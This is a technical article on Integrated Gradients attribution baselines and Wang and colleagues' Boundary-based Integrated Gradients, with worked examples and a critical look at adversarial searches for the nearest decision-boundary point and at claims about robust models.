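# Decision-boundary baselines for feature attribution, and what a straight integration path can capture

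## Integrated gradients, baselines and decision boundaries

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score, called its attribution, for its share in the output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and researchers usually plot the scores as a heat map over the image. One of the most widely used methods is Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

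IG measures each feature's attribution against a baseline, a second input that stands for the absence of whatever the model responded to. For images, the baseline is usually a black image. IG adds up the model's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, list the baseline and the path among IG's weaknesses, along with numerical error and the long stretches between baseline and input where many networks' output is flat. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, kept the straight line but moved the baseline to the nearest point at which the classifier changes its decision. Other researchers have replaced the straight line with a curved path.

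The model is a function $F$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into one number, which for a classifier is usually the score of one class. An attribution of $F(x)$ relative to a baseline $x'$ is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one per feature. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, infinitely many attributions are possible because there are $n$ unknown shares and only one output to divide. Researchers therefore write down properties that a sensible division should have and look for methods that satisfy them.

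### Why one gradient is not enough

For a linear model, the obvious attribution for a feature is its coefficient times its value. The closest equivalent to the coefficients in a neural network is the gradient, whose entries $\partial F/\partial x_i$ are the rates at which the output changes with each feature. A single backward pass computes all of them.

The trouble is that a slope is local. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one input and one ReLU, the standard unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$:

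$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$, and then stays at 1. Between the baseline $x' = 0$ and the input $x = 2$, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only one feature can be responsible. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so an attribution based on that gradient is also zero.

Large networks behave in much the same way, a phenomenon called saturation. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) tested Inception V4, an image classifier, on images faded in from a baseline. The score of the correct class rose early in the fade, then flattened, and was barely changing at the full image. The gradient at the full image therefore carries little information about how the score reached its final value.

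### Adding up gradients along a path

The remedy is to collect slopes on the way from the baseline to the input. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be a path through input space, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The attribution of feature $i$ along this path is

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Over each small step along the path, the integrand multiplies the change in feature $i$ by the current slope of $F$ in that feature, which gives the part of the output change due to feature $i$. The integral adds up these parts. By the chain rule, the integrands for all features sum to the rate at which the output changes along the path, so the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ for any path from $x'$ to $x$.

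The path does affect each feature's share of the total. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, both features equal $\alpha$ along the straight path. The slope in each is also $\alpha$, so each feature receives $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$. If the path instead raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$, then $x_1$ receives nothing, because the slope in $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which is still zero while $x_1$ rises. $x_2$ then receives the whole 1.

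IG is the case of the straight path, $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Feature $i$ then moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, which comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

IG multiplies a feature's change from its baseline value by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the path. In the one-ReLU example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the rise in output.

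For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand. Practitioners replace it with a Riemann sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point requires one gradient computation. On the one-ReLU example, five points give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96, against a true value of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. The number remains a matter of convention. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use 200 points and a black baseline as "standard practice", and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. Checking whether the attributions add up to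 roughly $F(x) - F(x')$ takes little computation. If they do not, the sum needs more points. Even when they do, individual attributions may be inaccurate, because their errors can cancel in the total.

### Four properties

Sundararajan and colleagues defend IG mainly by its formal properties because they distrust the empirical tests. If altering the top-ranked pixels lowers the score, the attribution may have correctly identified the pixels that matter, or the altered image may be unlike those the network was trained on.

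Completeness, the property just used for the check, means that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It holds for every path of the kind defined above. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, as it is for most classifiers on a black image, the attributions approximately divide $F(x)$ among the input features and can be interpreted without reference to the baseline.

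Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Second, if the function does not depend on a feature, that feature must receive zero. The plain gradient fails the first part, as the one-ReLU example shows. A complete method always satisfies it, because the attributions sum to the difference in outputs and only the changed feature can account for that difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that when several features differ, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them receives a nonzero attribution.

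Implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive equal attributions, even if they are implemented differently. Path integrals satisfy this requirement because a gradient depends only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass finite differences or relevance scores back through the layers, violate implementation invariance.

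Symmetry requires $x_i$ and $x_j$ to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. In the product example, the path that changes $x_1$ first violates symmetry. The straight path satisfies it, and Sundararajan and colleagues claim that no other single path always does. For the same product and input $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey move the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, which changes the IG attributions from $(1/2, 1/2)$ to $(0, 1)$. Swapping the features still never changes the output, but their baseline values now differ, so symmetry no longer requires equal attributions.

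Both answers are complete and correct for their baselines. The first divides $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$ between the features, and the second divides $F(1,1) - F(1,0)$. None of the four properties gives a reason to prefer one baseline to the other.

### What counts as missing

Because the IG formula multiplies by $(x_i - x'_i)$, a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline scores exactly zero, however large its gradients. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero. Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the heat map leaves out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour has the same defect for pixels of that colour.

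In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) discuss a method related to integrated gradients. They treat a feature's baseline value as a model of that feature's absence, and say that an absent feature should get no credit. Values that really amount to absence are hard to find. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and also conveys "a complete absence of signal". For images they choose black, though they grant that random noise would also qualify.

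A zero baseline treats 0 as the absence of a feature. This is defensible for a photograph of a bright object but poor for many other kinds of data. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A patient with a reading of 0 would be in mortal danger, and the model might well have learned that low readings are dangerous, but IG with a zero baseline would attribute none of that patient's prediction to blood sugar.

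Using the mean instead treats a missing feature as an average one. Each value is then ordinary on its own, but the combination may not be. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, Sarpong and Commey describe the mean as a uniform grey image, which resembles no photograph in the collection. With this baseline, grey pixels rather than black ones always receive zero attribution.

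A blurred baseline keeps the input's rough layout and colours but removes fine detail, so "missing" means "missing its detail". Blurring hardly changes a pixel that closely resembles its neighbours, so that pixel gets little credit, while edges and textures get more. Whether this bias is a fault depends on whether the classifier relies on edges and textures, which is the kind of thing the attribution was supposed to reveal.

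The fourth convention averages IG over many baseline images drawn from the training data, a method Erion and colleagues named expected gradients. A missing pixel could then have had any value that occurs in the data, so no colour is systematically left out. Completeness still holds, with the average output over the sampled baselines in place of $F(x')$. The estimate converges more slowly than plain IG, so it takes more computation, and one must still choose which distribution to draw from. Noise images are an alternative, but drawing each pixel independently ignores the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels in photographs.

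The choice of baseline has a large effect in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on 500 ImageNet images, IG's DiffID (the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better) was 0.156 with a zero baseline and 0.304 with a blurred one. This does not show that blurred baselines explain better, because the insertion and deletion tests also use a baseline.

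When a test removes pixels to evaluate an attribution method, the result depends on what replaces them. When Sturmfels and colleagues removed top-ranked pixels from 1,000 test images by blurring them, the blurred baseline did especially well. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied the replacement values used in insertion and deletion tests and found none that both removed the information in a region and kept the image close to the training data. They also proved that the replacement value affects which methods are optimal even for a linear model. IG is among the optimal methods on the deletion score if removed pixels are set to zero, and plain gradients are optimal if removed pixels receive uniform noise.

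One way to define absence is by the model's output, without fixing the pixel values. Martino and Tschiatschek use a uniform prediction over all classes as their reference and look for an input that produces a prediction close to it. They mention that a tie between two classes could also serve as the reference. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the top prediction.

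### Decision boundaries and the search for them

A classifier computes a score $f_j(x)$ for every class $j$ and predicts the class with the highest. Call the predicted class $c$. The margin is its lead over the strongest rival:

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x)$$

With scores of 5, 3.5 and 1, the margin is 1.5. If the input changes while $c$ stays fixed, the margin is positive while $c$ has the highest score, zero on the decision boundary, and negative beyond it. Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which preserves the order of the classes. The boundary is therefore the same for scores and probabilities, but the gradients and attributions differ.

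In a two-class linear classifier, the boundary is a flat surface, $w \cdot x + b = 0$, and the gradient is $w$ everywhere. Since $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, the gradient at any input gives the boundary's orientation.

A ReLU network is linear only in patches. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. All inputs that share one pattern of on and off form an activation region, a flat-sided cell of input space (Wang and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, call it a polytope). Within a region $P$ the network is exactly linear, $F(x) = w_P \cdot x + b_P$, and its gradient is the constant $w_P$. The gradient can jump where one region meets the next. The one-ReLU example has two regions, which meet at $x = 1$. For such networks the IG integral becomes a finite sum,

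$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_P \lambda_P\, (w_P)_i$$

where $\lambda_P$ is the fraction of the straight path that lies in region $P$. A long path from a black image may cross a great many regions, some of them far from the input and of doubtful relevance to it. If baseline and input lie in the same region, the sum has one term and a single gradient suffices.

The decision boundary of a ReLU network also consists of flat pieces, but the gradient at an input can give the wrong direction for the nearby boundary. If a piece of the boundary passes through the input's region, the gradient of the margin is perpendicular to that piece. Otherwise, the gradient is perpendicular only to the surface where the region's linear formula would reach a tie if it held beyond the region. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens often. They cite evidence that attacks on classifiers usually succeed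 more often when they recompute the gradient at every step than when they take one step along the first gradient.

Those attacks produce adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough that the classifier assigns them to another class. The nearest adversarial example lies just across the nearest piece of the boundary, so searching for adversarial examples can also locate the boundary. Finding the exact nearest point is NP-hard for piecewise-linear networks, so in practice researchers approximate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps that raise the classifier's error on the original class, and after each step pulls the point back into a ball of fixed radius around the input. The Carlini–Wagner search minimises the size of the alteration plus a penalty that stays positive while the original class has the highest score. Either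 search can stop at a crossing that is not the closest, so the distance it returns is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

Because of adversarial examples, Sundararajan and colleagues asked for a baseline with a complete absence of signal, not just a near-zero score. They warned that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce an input whose score for "elephant" is zero, and that attributions measured from that input may show artefacts of how it was constructed. Four years later, Wang and colleagues deliberately used the nearest adversarial example as their baseline.

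## Boundary-based Integrated Gradients: taking the nearest boundary point as baseline

In the 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation of a classification should show which features the classifier used to place the input on its side of the decision boundary, and in what proportions. For this purpose, the orientation of the boundary near the input matters more than how much the score rises between a black image and the input. They propose two attribution methods on this basis. The Boundary-based Saliency Map is the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is IG with that point as its baseline.

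### The argument from the boundary's normal

The normal of a surface is a vector perpendicular to it. In a two-class linear classifier, a saliency map (the plain gradient used as an attribution) gives the boundary's normal for every input, and so does the average gradient in the IG formula. Wang and colleagues hold that only the normal faithfully explains such a classifier. Another vector can point towards higher scores and still misstate how much each feature matters. If the weights are $(2, 1)$, moving along $(1, 1)$ raises the score, but $(1, 1)$ gives the two features equal weight although the first matters twice as much.

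The boundary of a ReLU network has many flat pieces with different normals, and Wang and colleagues choose the normal of the piece closest to the input. The gradient at the input can miss this normal if the closest piece lies in another activation region. Two features and one ReLU are enough to show how. Let the margin be

$$m(p) = (p_1 - 1) + (p_2 - 1) + \min(p_1 - 1,\ 0.8)$$

The last term equals $(p_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(p_1 - 1.8)$, so there are two activation regions, which meet at the line $p_1 = 1.8$. To the left of this line, the margin is $2(p_1 - 1) + (p_2 - 1)$, with gradient $(2, 1)$. To the right, it is $p_1 + p_2 - 1.2$, with gradient $(1, 1)$.

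The input $(3, 2)$ lies in the right-hand region and has a margin of 3.8. Its gradient, $(1, 1)$, suggests that the features matter equally. But the nearest boundary point is $(1, 1)$, in the left-hand region at a distance of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and the normal there is $(2, 1)$. The gradient at the input is perpendicular to the line $p_1 + p_2 = 1.2$, where the right-hand formula would give a tie. Only the part of that line with $p_1$ above 1.8 is on the actual boundary, and $p_2$ is below $-0.6$ there. If the features cannot be negative, as with pixel intensities, the gradient at the input is not normal to any part of the boundary.

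Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) met a related difficulty with small digit classifiers in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*. Their method is designed to prove that no adversarial example lies within a given distance of an input. It extends each piece of the decision boundary beyond the region where it holds and finds the point on the extended piece nearest the input. Sometimes that point falls outside the region and still belongs to the original class, so it doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists within that distance. For this reason, the simplest version of the method reached no verdict on 7 to 16 of 100 test images, depending on the network.

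### When the gradient at the input is close enough

The gradient at the input is a good substitute for the normal if it changes little on the way to the boundary. Let $g(x)$ be the saliency map. Wang and colleagues call it $(\lambda, \delta)$-locally robust at $x$ if, for every point $x''$ within distance $\delta$ of $x$,

$$\|g(x'') - g(x)\| \le \lambda\, \|x'' - x\|$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length. Proposition 1 applies when the nearest boundary point $x'$ lies within $\delta$ of the input. If $n$ is the normal at $x'$, then

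$$\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda\, \|x - x'\|$$

Wang and colleagues set $n$ equal to the gradient at $x'$, so the inequality is simply the definition applied to $x'$. The bound's usefulness depends on $\lambda$ and the distance. In the example, the gradient changes by $(1, 0)$, which has length 1, and the left-hand region begins 1.2 away from the input. The smallest possible $\lambda$ is therefore $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$, and the bound is $0.83 \times 2.24 \approx 1.86$. The true difference is 1, so the bound holds. The bound also exceeds the length of the gradient at the input, 1.41, so it allows the normal to point in any direction.

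Setting $n$ equal to a gradient is exact only for the gradient of the margin, which is the predicted class's score $f_c$ minus a rival's score. Wang and colleagues differentiate $f_c$ alone, but the boundary is where the two scores are equal. Suppose that at the boundary $f_c$ has gradient $(3, 1)$ and the rival's score has gradient $(1, 1)$. The normal is parallel to the difference, $(2, 0)$. The second feature raises both scores equally, so it does not affect which class wins, but the gradient of $f_c$ still gives it credit.

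Smoothing a classifier is one way to make its gradient change more slowly. Randomised smoothing predicts the class that the original classifier chooses most often on copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The corresponding gradient is an average over the noisy copies, so it changes gradually from one activation region to the next.

Theorem 1 in the 2021 paper concerns a single-layer network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$. It bounds the difference between the smoothed gradients at the input and at the nearest adversarial example by a quantity proportional to $1/\sigma$, provided the gradients in between do not become too short. More noise would then bring the gradient at the input closer to the boundary's normal. The proof has a gap. Wang and colleagues first bound the difference by a constant times $\|x - x'\| / \sigma^2$, then replace $\|x - x'\|$ with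 a radius, proportional to $\sigma$, within which smoothing guarantees there is no boundary. This radius is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but the replacement requires an upper bound.

When the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, Wang and colleagues had replaced the theorem with one that gives a bound decreasing in $\sigma$ and claims no rate. In the new proof, the smoothed gradient for class $i$ is

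$$g(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i \cdot x}{s}\right) w_i$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is proportional to $\sigma$. This gradient points along $w_i$ at every input, and only its length varies. A one-layer network therefore cannot show whether smoothing turns the gradient towards the normal, which was the difficulty in the two-region example. Nor does a falling bound mean a falling difference. If $w_i \cdot x$ is 1 at the input and 0.2 at the boundary, the two gradients differ by almost nothing at $s = 0.05$, by 32% of the length of $w_i$ at $s = 0.5$, and by 15% at $s = 2$.

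The support for deeper networks is experimental. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on 500 ImageNet images. They made 50 noisy copies of each image and ran PGD on the copies together until fewer than 10% kept the original class. The L2 distance between the smoothed gradient at the input and the one at the boundary shrank as they increased $\sigma$. But averaging over more noise also tends to shorten gradients, and two short vectors are close in L2 distance whatever their directions.

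### The two methods

Without a robust or smoothed model, Wang and colleagues propose going to the boundary and taking the gradient there. For an input $x$ with predicted class $c$, let $x'$ be the closest adversarial example, so that every point nearer to $x$ still belongs to class $c$. The Boundary-based Saliency Map is

$$\mathrm{BSM}(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x')}{\partial x'}$$

With the margin in place of $f_c$, the two-region example gives $(2, 1)$, the correct normal.

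A single piece of boundary may describe the neighbourhood poorly, since even a small network has many pieces close to a typical input. BIG draws on more of them by integrating from $x'$ to $x$ along the straight path:

$$\mathrm{BIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_P \lambda_P\, (w_P)_i$$

The second form is the region sum for IG with a new baseline. BIG averages the gradients of the regions the path crosses, weighted by the length of path inside each, and multiplies the average by the displacement from the boundary. These weights, $\lambda_P$, are unrelated to the $\lambda$ in Proposition 1.

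In the example the path runs from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 2)$. The first feature rises from 1 to 3 and reaches 1.8 after 40% of the path. The average gradient is

$$0.4 \times (2, 1) + 0.6 \times (1, 1) = (1.4,\ 1.0)$$

and multiplying by the displacement $(2, 1)$ gives BIG scores of $(2.8, 1.0)$. They add up to 3.8, the input's margin, because the margin at the baseline is zero.

IG with a zero baseline takes a longer path, from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 2)$, and 60% of it lies in the left-hand region. The average gradient is $(1.6, 1.0)$ and the displacement is $(3, 2)$, so the scores are $(4.8, 2.0)$. They sum to 6.8 because the margin at $(0, 0)$ is $-3$. The path crosses the decision boundary at $(1.125, 0.75)$. The classifier assigns the inputs on the path before that point to the rival class, and this stretch contributes $(2.25, 0.75)$ to the final scores.

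| Attribution for the input $(3, 2)$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Boundary-based Saliency Map | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| BIG | 2.8 | 1.0 | 74% |
| IG, zero baseline | 4.8 | 2.0 | 71% |

BIG gives the first feature a larger share than the normal does, even though 60% of its average comes from the region where the two slopes are equal. This is because the shortest path to a flat piece of boundary runs along its normal, so the displacement $(2, 1)$ favours the first feature before BIG multiplies it by a slope. BIG's scores are therefore not a blend of normals, contrary to the argument that motivated them.

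Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gradients in the average are normal only to extensions of the boundary, not to any real piece of it. In the example, most of the weight goes to $(1, 1)$, which they would reject as an explanation on its own. They justify BIG by its locality, since the path from the boundary avoids the distant regions that a path from a black image crosses. The example is too small to test this, because both paths cross the same two regions and give similar shares.

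Wang and colleagues illustrate BIG with a photograph of a black dog and a white dog, which ResNet50 labels as a Labrador retriever. IG with a black baseline gives much of the credit to the white dog and mixed positive and negative scores to the black one. Using a white baseline changes these attributions. BIG gives most of the credit to the black dog. When Wang and colleagues masked each dog in turn, the prediction changed to English foxhound without the black dog but stayed the same without the white one. BIG's attribution was correct for this photograph, but one chosen example cannot establish how often it would be.

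The same substitution works for other attribution methods. *Implementation of Boundary Attributions for Normal (Vector) Explanations*, the code released by Wang and colleagues, also includes boundary versions of DeepLIFT and the smoothed gradient.

### Why the exact nearest point is out of reach

Both definitions require the closest adversarial example. Finding it means proving that no nearer one exists, and the candidates lie in many activation regions. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that searches these regions in order of distance. GeoCert starts in the input's region and puts that region's faces in a queue ordered by their distance from the input. It then repeatedly crosses the nearest face in the queue and adds the faces of the new region. The search ends when the nearest item in the queue is a piece of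 the decision boundary. A region can have as many faces as the network has ReLUs, and the number of regions to search grows quickly with the size of the network.

Fromherz and colleagues timed GeoCert on digit classifiers that are tiny by current standards. For each of 100 images, they checked only whether a boundary lay within 0.25 of the image, with a limit of 120 seconds. GeoCert failed to finish on 9 images for a network with three layers of 20 neurons, and on 80 for a network with nine such layers. Their own method was much faster on both networks but still ran out of time on 37 images with the larger one. That network has only 180 hidden neurons, whereas ResNet50 applies millions of ReLUs to each image.

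Wang and colleagues say that finding the nearest boundary point is NP-hard. They cite Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, whose proof relies on an earlier reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Approximating the distance to the boundary with a guarantee is also hard, at least for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all features. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true L1 distance in a network with $n$ neurons, unless P = NP.

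### The search that Wang and colleagues use

In place of an exact method, Wang and colleagues run several attacks one after another and take the best result:

1. PGD runs with a series of radii. For the standard ImageNet network there are seven, from 0.14 to 1.1, with up to 100 steps at each.
2. The Carlini–Wagner search runs for up to 100 steps.
3. AutoPGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, runs with two different loss functions.
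4. The procedure compares the adversarial examples from all these runs and returns the one closest to the input. If there are none, it returns the last point that PGD reached.

At these settings the search can take a thousand gradient computations or more for one image. The integral that follows uses 20 points.

Wang and colleagues report the average L2 distance from the input to the point found, first with PGD alone and then with Carlini–Wagner added. Adding AutoPGD left every average unchanged to three decimal places. The robust networks in the table come from adversarial training, which trains a network to correctly classify adversarial examples within a chosen radius. An L∞ radius limits how much any single pixel value can change.

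| Network | PGD alone | With Carlini–Wagner | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 0.549 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, robust, L2 radius 3.0 | 2.870 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, robust, L∞ radius 4/255 | 2.385 | 2.058 | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, robust, L∞ radius 8/255 | 2.378 | 1.949 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.412 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, robust, L2 radius 0.5 | 1.288 | 1.096 | 99.9% |

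These distances are very short. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a uniform mid-grey colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is 194 units away from a black one. A boundary baseline for the standard ImageNet network is about half a unit from the input image and would look identical to that image.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, PGD alone overestimated the distance to the boundary more than threefold. This is probably because PGD raises the classifier's error as far as its ball allows, so it tends to finish near the edge. The smallest ball had a radius of 0.2, which is larger than the average distance found after adding Carlini–Wagner. On the standard ImageNet network, adding Carlini–Wagner made almost no difference. PGD may have already come close to the boundary, or both searches may have missed nearer crossings.

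We can measure how far such searches fall short only on very small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues trained a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and used a verification program to find the closest adversarial example of a chosen class. The program finished in 38 of 90 cases. In those cases, the Carlini–Wagner results were on average within 12% of the optimum, measured by the largest change to any pixel. In many of them, though, the closest example was 30% or 40% nearer, because the search had settled in a local minimum. Restarting it from random nearby points helped little.

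A boundary point slightly farther away than the nearest one can give very different attributions. In the two-region example, suppose a search follows the input's gradient, $(1, 1)$, straight back to the boundary. It reaches $(4/3, 1/3)$, which is 2.36 from the input, only 5% farther than the nearest point. The path from there spends 28% of its length in the left-hand region, and the BIG scores become $(2.13, 1.67)$ instead of $(2.8, 1.0)$. Both pairs sum to 3.8, so a completeness check would not reveal the mistake. Average distances like those in the table are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the BIG scores are.

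### Failed searches

On the standard ImageNet network, the search found no adversarial example for 27.9% of images. In those cases the baseline is PGD's last point, which still belongs to the predicted class. BIG therefore attributes only the change in score between two inputs on the same side of the boundary, and the Boundary-based Saliency Map becomes the gradient at a point with no known relation to the boundary. If the same rate holds for the 1,500 ImageNet images in the main experiments, about 420 of the standard network's "boundary" baselines were not on the boundary.

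Wang and colleagues attribute the higher success rates on robust networks to the larger radii they used there. Too small a radius would explain the failures on the standard network if its boundary were often more than 1.1 away, but that seems unlikely. The networks came from *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), which reports their accuracy under attack. The standard ResNet50 classifies 76.13% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, but only 3.35% under attacks of L2 radius 0.5 and 0.44% at radius 1.0. So nearly every image it classifies correctly has an adversarial example within radius 1.0. Wang and colleagues drew their images from ten easily recognised classes, which may lie somewhat farther from the boundary, but in most of the failures the search probably missed a boundary point within its radius.

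### Alignment in robust models

Other researchers had already noticed that heat maps for adversarially trained networks are cleaner and follow the visible object more closely. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* proposes that these networks have smoother decision boundaries, so their ordinary gradients are closer to the boundary normals. To test this, Wang and colleagues computed the L2 distance between each standard attribution and its boundary version on 1,500 ImageNet images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, all of which the networks classified correctly.

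| Network | Saliency map to boundary version | IG to BIG |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| ImageNet, robust, L2 radius 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, robust, L∞ radius 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, robust, L∞ radius 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.96 | 31.22 |
| CIFAR-10, robust, L2 radius 0.5 | 1.23 | 2.73 |

The distances fall in every robust network, and for L∞ training they fall further at the larger radius. On ImageNet, training with an L2 radius of 3.0 cuts the distance between saliency maps by a factor of 21 and the distance between IG and BIG by a factor of 25.

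But L2 distance depends on both direction and length, and the argument about normals concerns only direction. Adversarial training teaches a network not to react to small changes in its input, which should shorten its gradients. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues also gave cosine distances for the saliency maps. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. It fell from 0.28 to 0.13 on ImageNet (an angle of about 44 degrees shrinking to 30) and from 0.44 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (about 56 degrees to 18). If each saliency map is roughly as long as its boundary version, the change of angle on ImageNet would reduce L2 distance by a factor of only about 1.5, and shorter gradients would account for the rest of the reduction.

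The alignment is therefore real but much weaker on ImageNet than it appears from the L2 figures. The slides give no cosine distances for IG and BIG, and the L2 figures for these methods are even harder to interpret. IG multiplies the average gradient by the image's difference from black, while BIG multiplies it by a displacement whose average length is 0.548 in the standard network, so their scores would differ greatly in size even if the average gradients were identical.

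The improvement does not follow from Proposition 1 alone. Its bound is $\lambda$ times the distance to the boundary, and that distance is almost five times as long in the network trained with an L2 radius of 3.0. The bound tightens only if $\lambda$ falls by more than that factor. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work linking robust predictions to stable gradients, but they do not report $\lambda$ for any of these networks.

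In the 2021 version, Wang and colleagues recommend training a robust model and using plain IG, because the explanations will be "effectively identical" to BIG's and require much less computation. That claim is too strong for ImageNet, where the angle between a saliency map and the boundary gradient averages about 30 degrees.

The "because" in the title is a claim that alignment with the boundary makes attributions better, and it needs evidence. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence within the standard ResNet50 by checking whether images with better-aligned saliency maps also had maps that fitted the labelled object more closely. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.46 on two measures of fit, and $-0.19$ and 0.07 on two others that they had devised. Adversarial training also changes more than the boundary. Bordt (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, found that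 L2 adversarial training brings gradients significantly closer to the data manifold, the thin part of pixel space in which natural images lie. Such gradients would look more like parts of a photograph and could produce cleaner heat maps whether or not they were normal to a nearby boundary.

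## What an attribution measured from the boundary means

BIG and zero-baseline IG can rank the same features in opposite orders. A linear classifier is enough to show this, since its gradient is the same everywhere and its nearest boundary point has an exact formula. Take two classes and the margin

$$m(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$$

The input $(3, 1)$ has a margin of 13. IG with baseline $(0, 0)$ multiplies each feature's value by its weight and gives scores of $(9, 4)$. The nearest boundary point is $(1.44, -1.08)$, and the displacement from there to the input is $(1.56, 2.08)$. Multiplying this displacement by the weights gives BIG scores of $(4.68, 8.32)$. Both pairs of scores sum to 13, but the first feature's share is 69% with the zero baseline and 36% with the boundary baseline.

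Both baselines have a margin of zero, so both lie on the decision boundary, but $(0, 0)$ is 3.16 from the input and the nearest boundary point is 2.6. Choosing a baseline on the boundary therefore isn't enough to determine the attributions, and BIG's scores depend on using the nearest boundary point.

### Squared weights

For any linear margin $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the shortest way to the boundary runs along $w$. Moving the input back by $t\,w$ lowers the margin by $t\,\|w\|^2$, so the margin reaches zero at $t = m(x)/\|w\|^2$. Feature $i$ has then moved by $m(x)\,w_i/\|w\|^2$. Multiplying by its slope, $w_i$, gives

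$$\mathrm{BIG}_i(x) = m(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

The feature's own value affects this score only through the margin, which is common to all features. In the example, the first feature receives $9/25$ of the margin and the second $16/25$, whatever the input. Three inputs with a margin of 13 show the contrast with IG:

| Input | IG, zero baseline | BIG |
|---|---|---|
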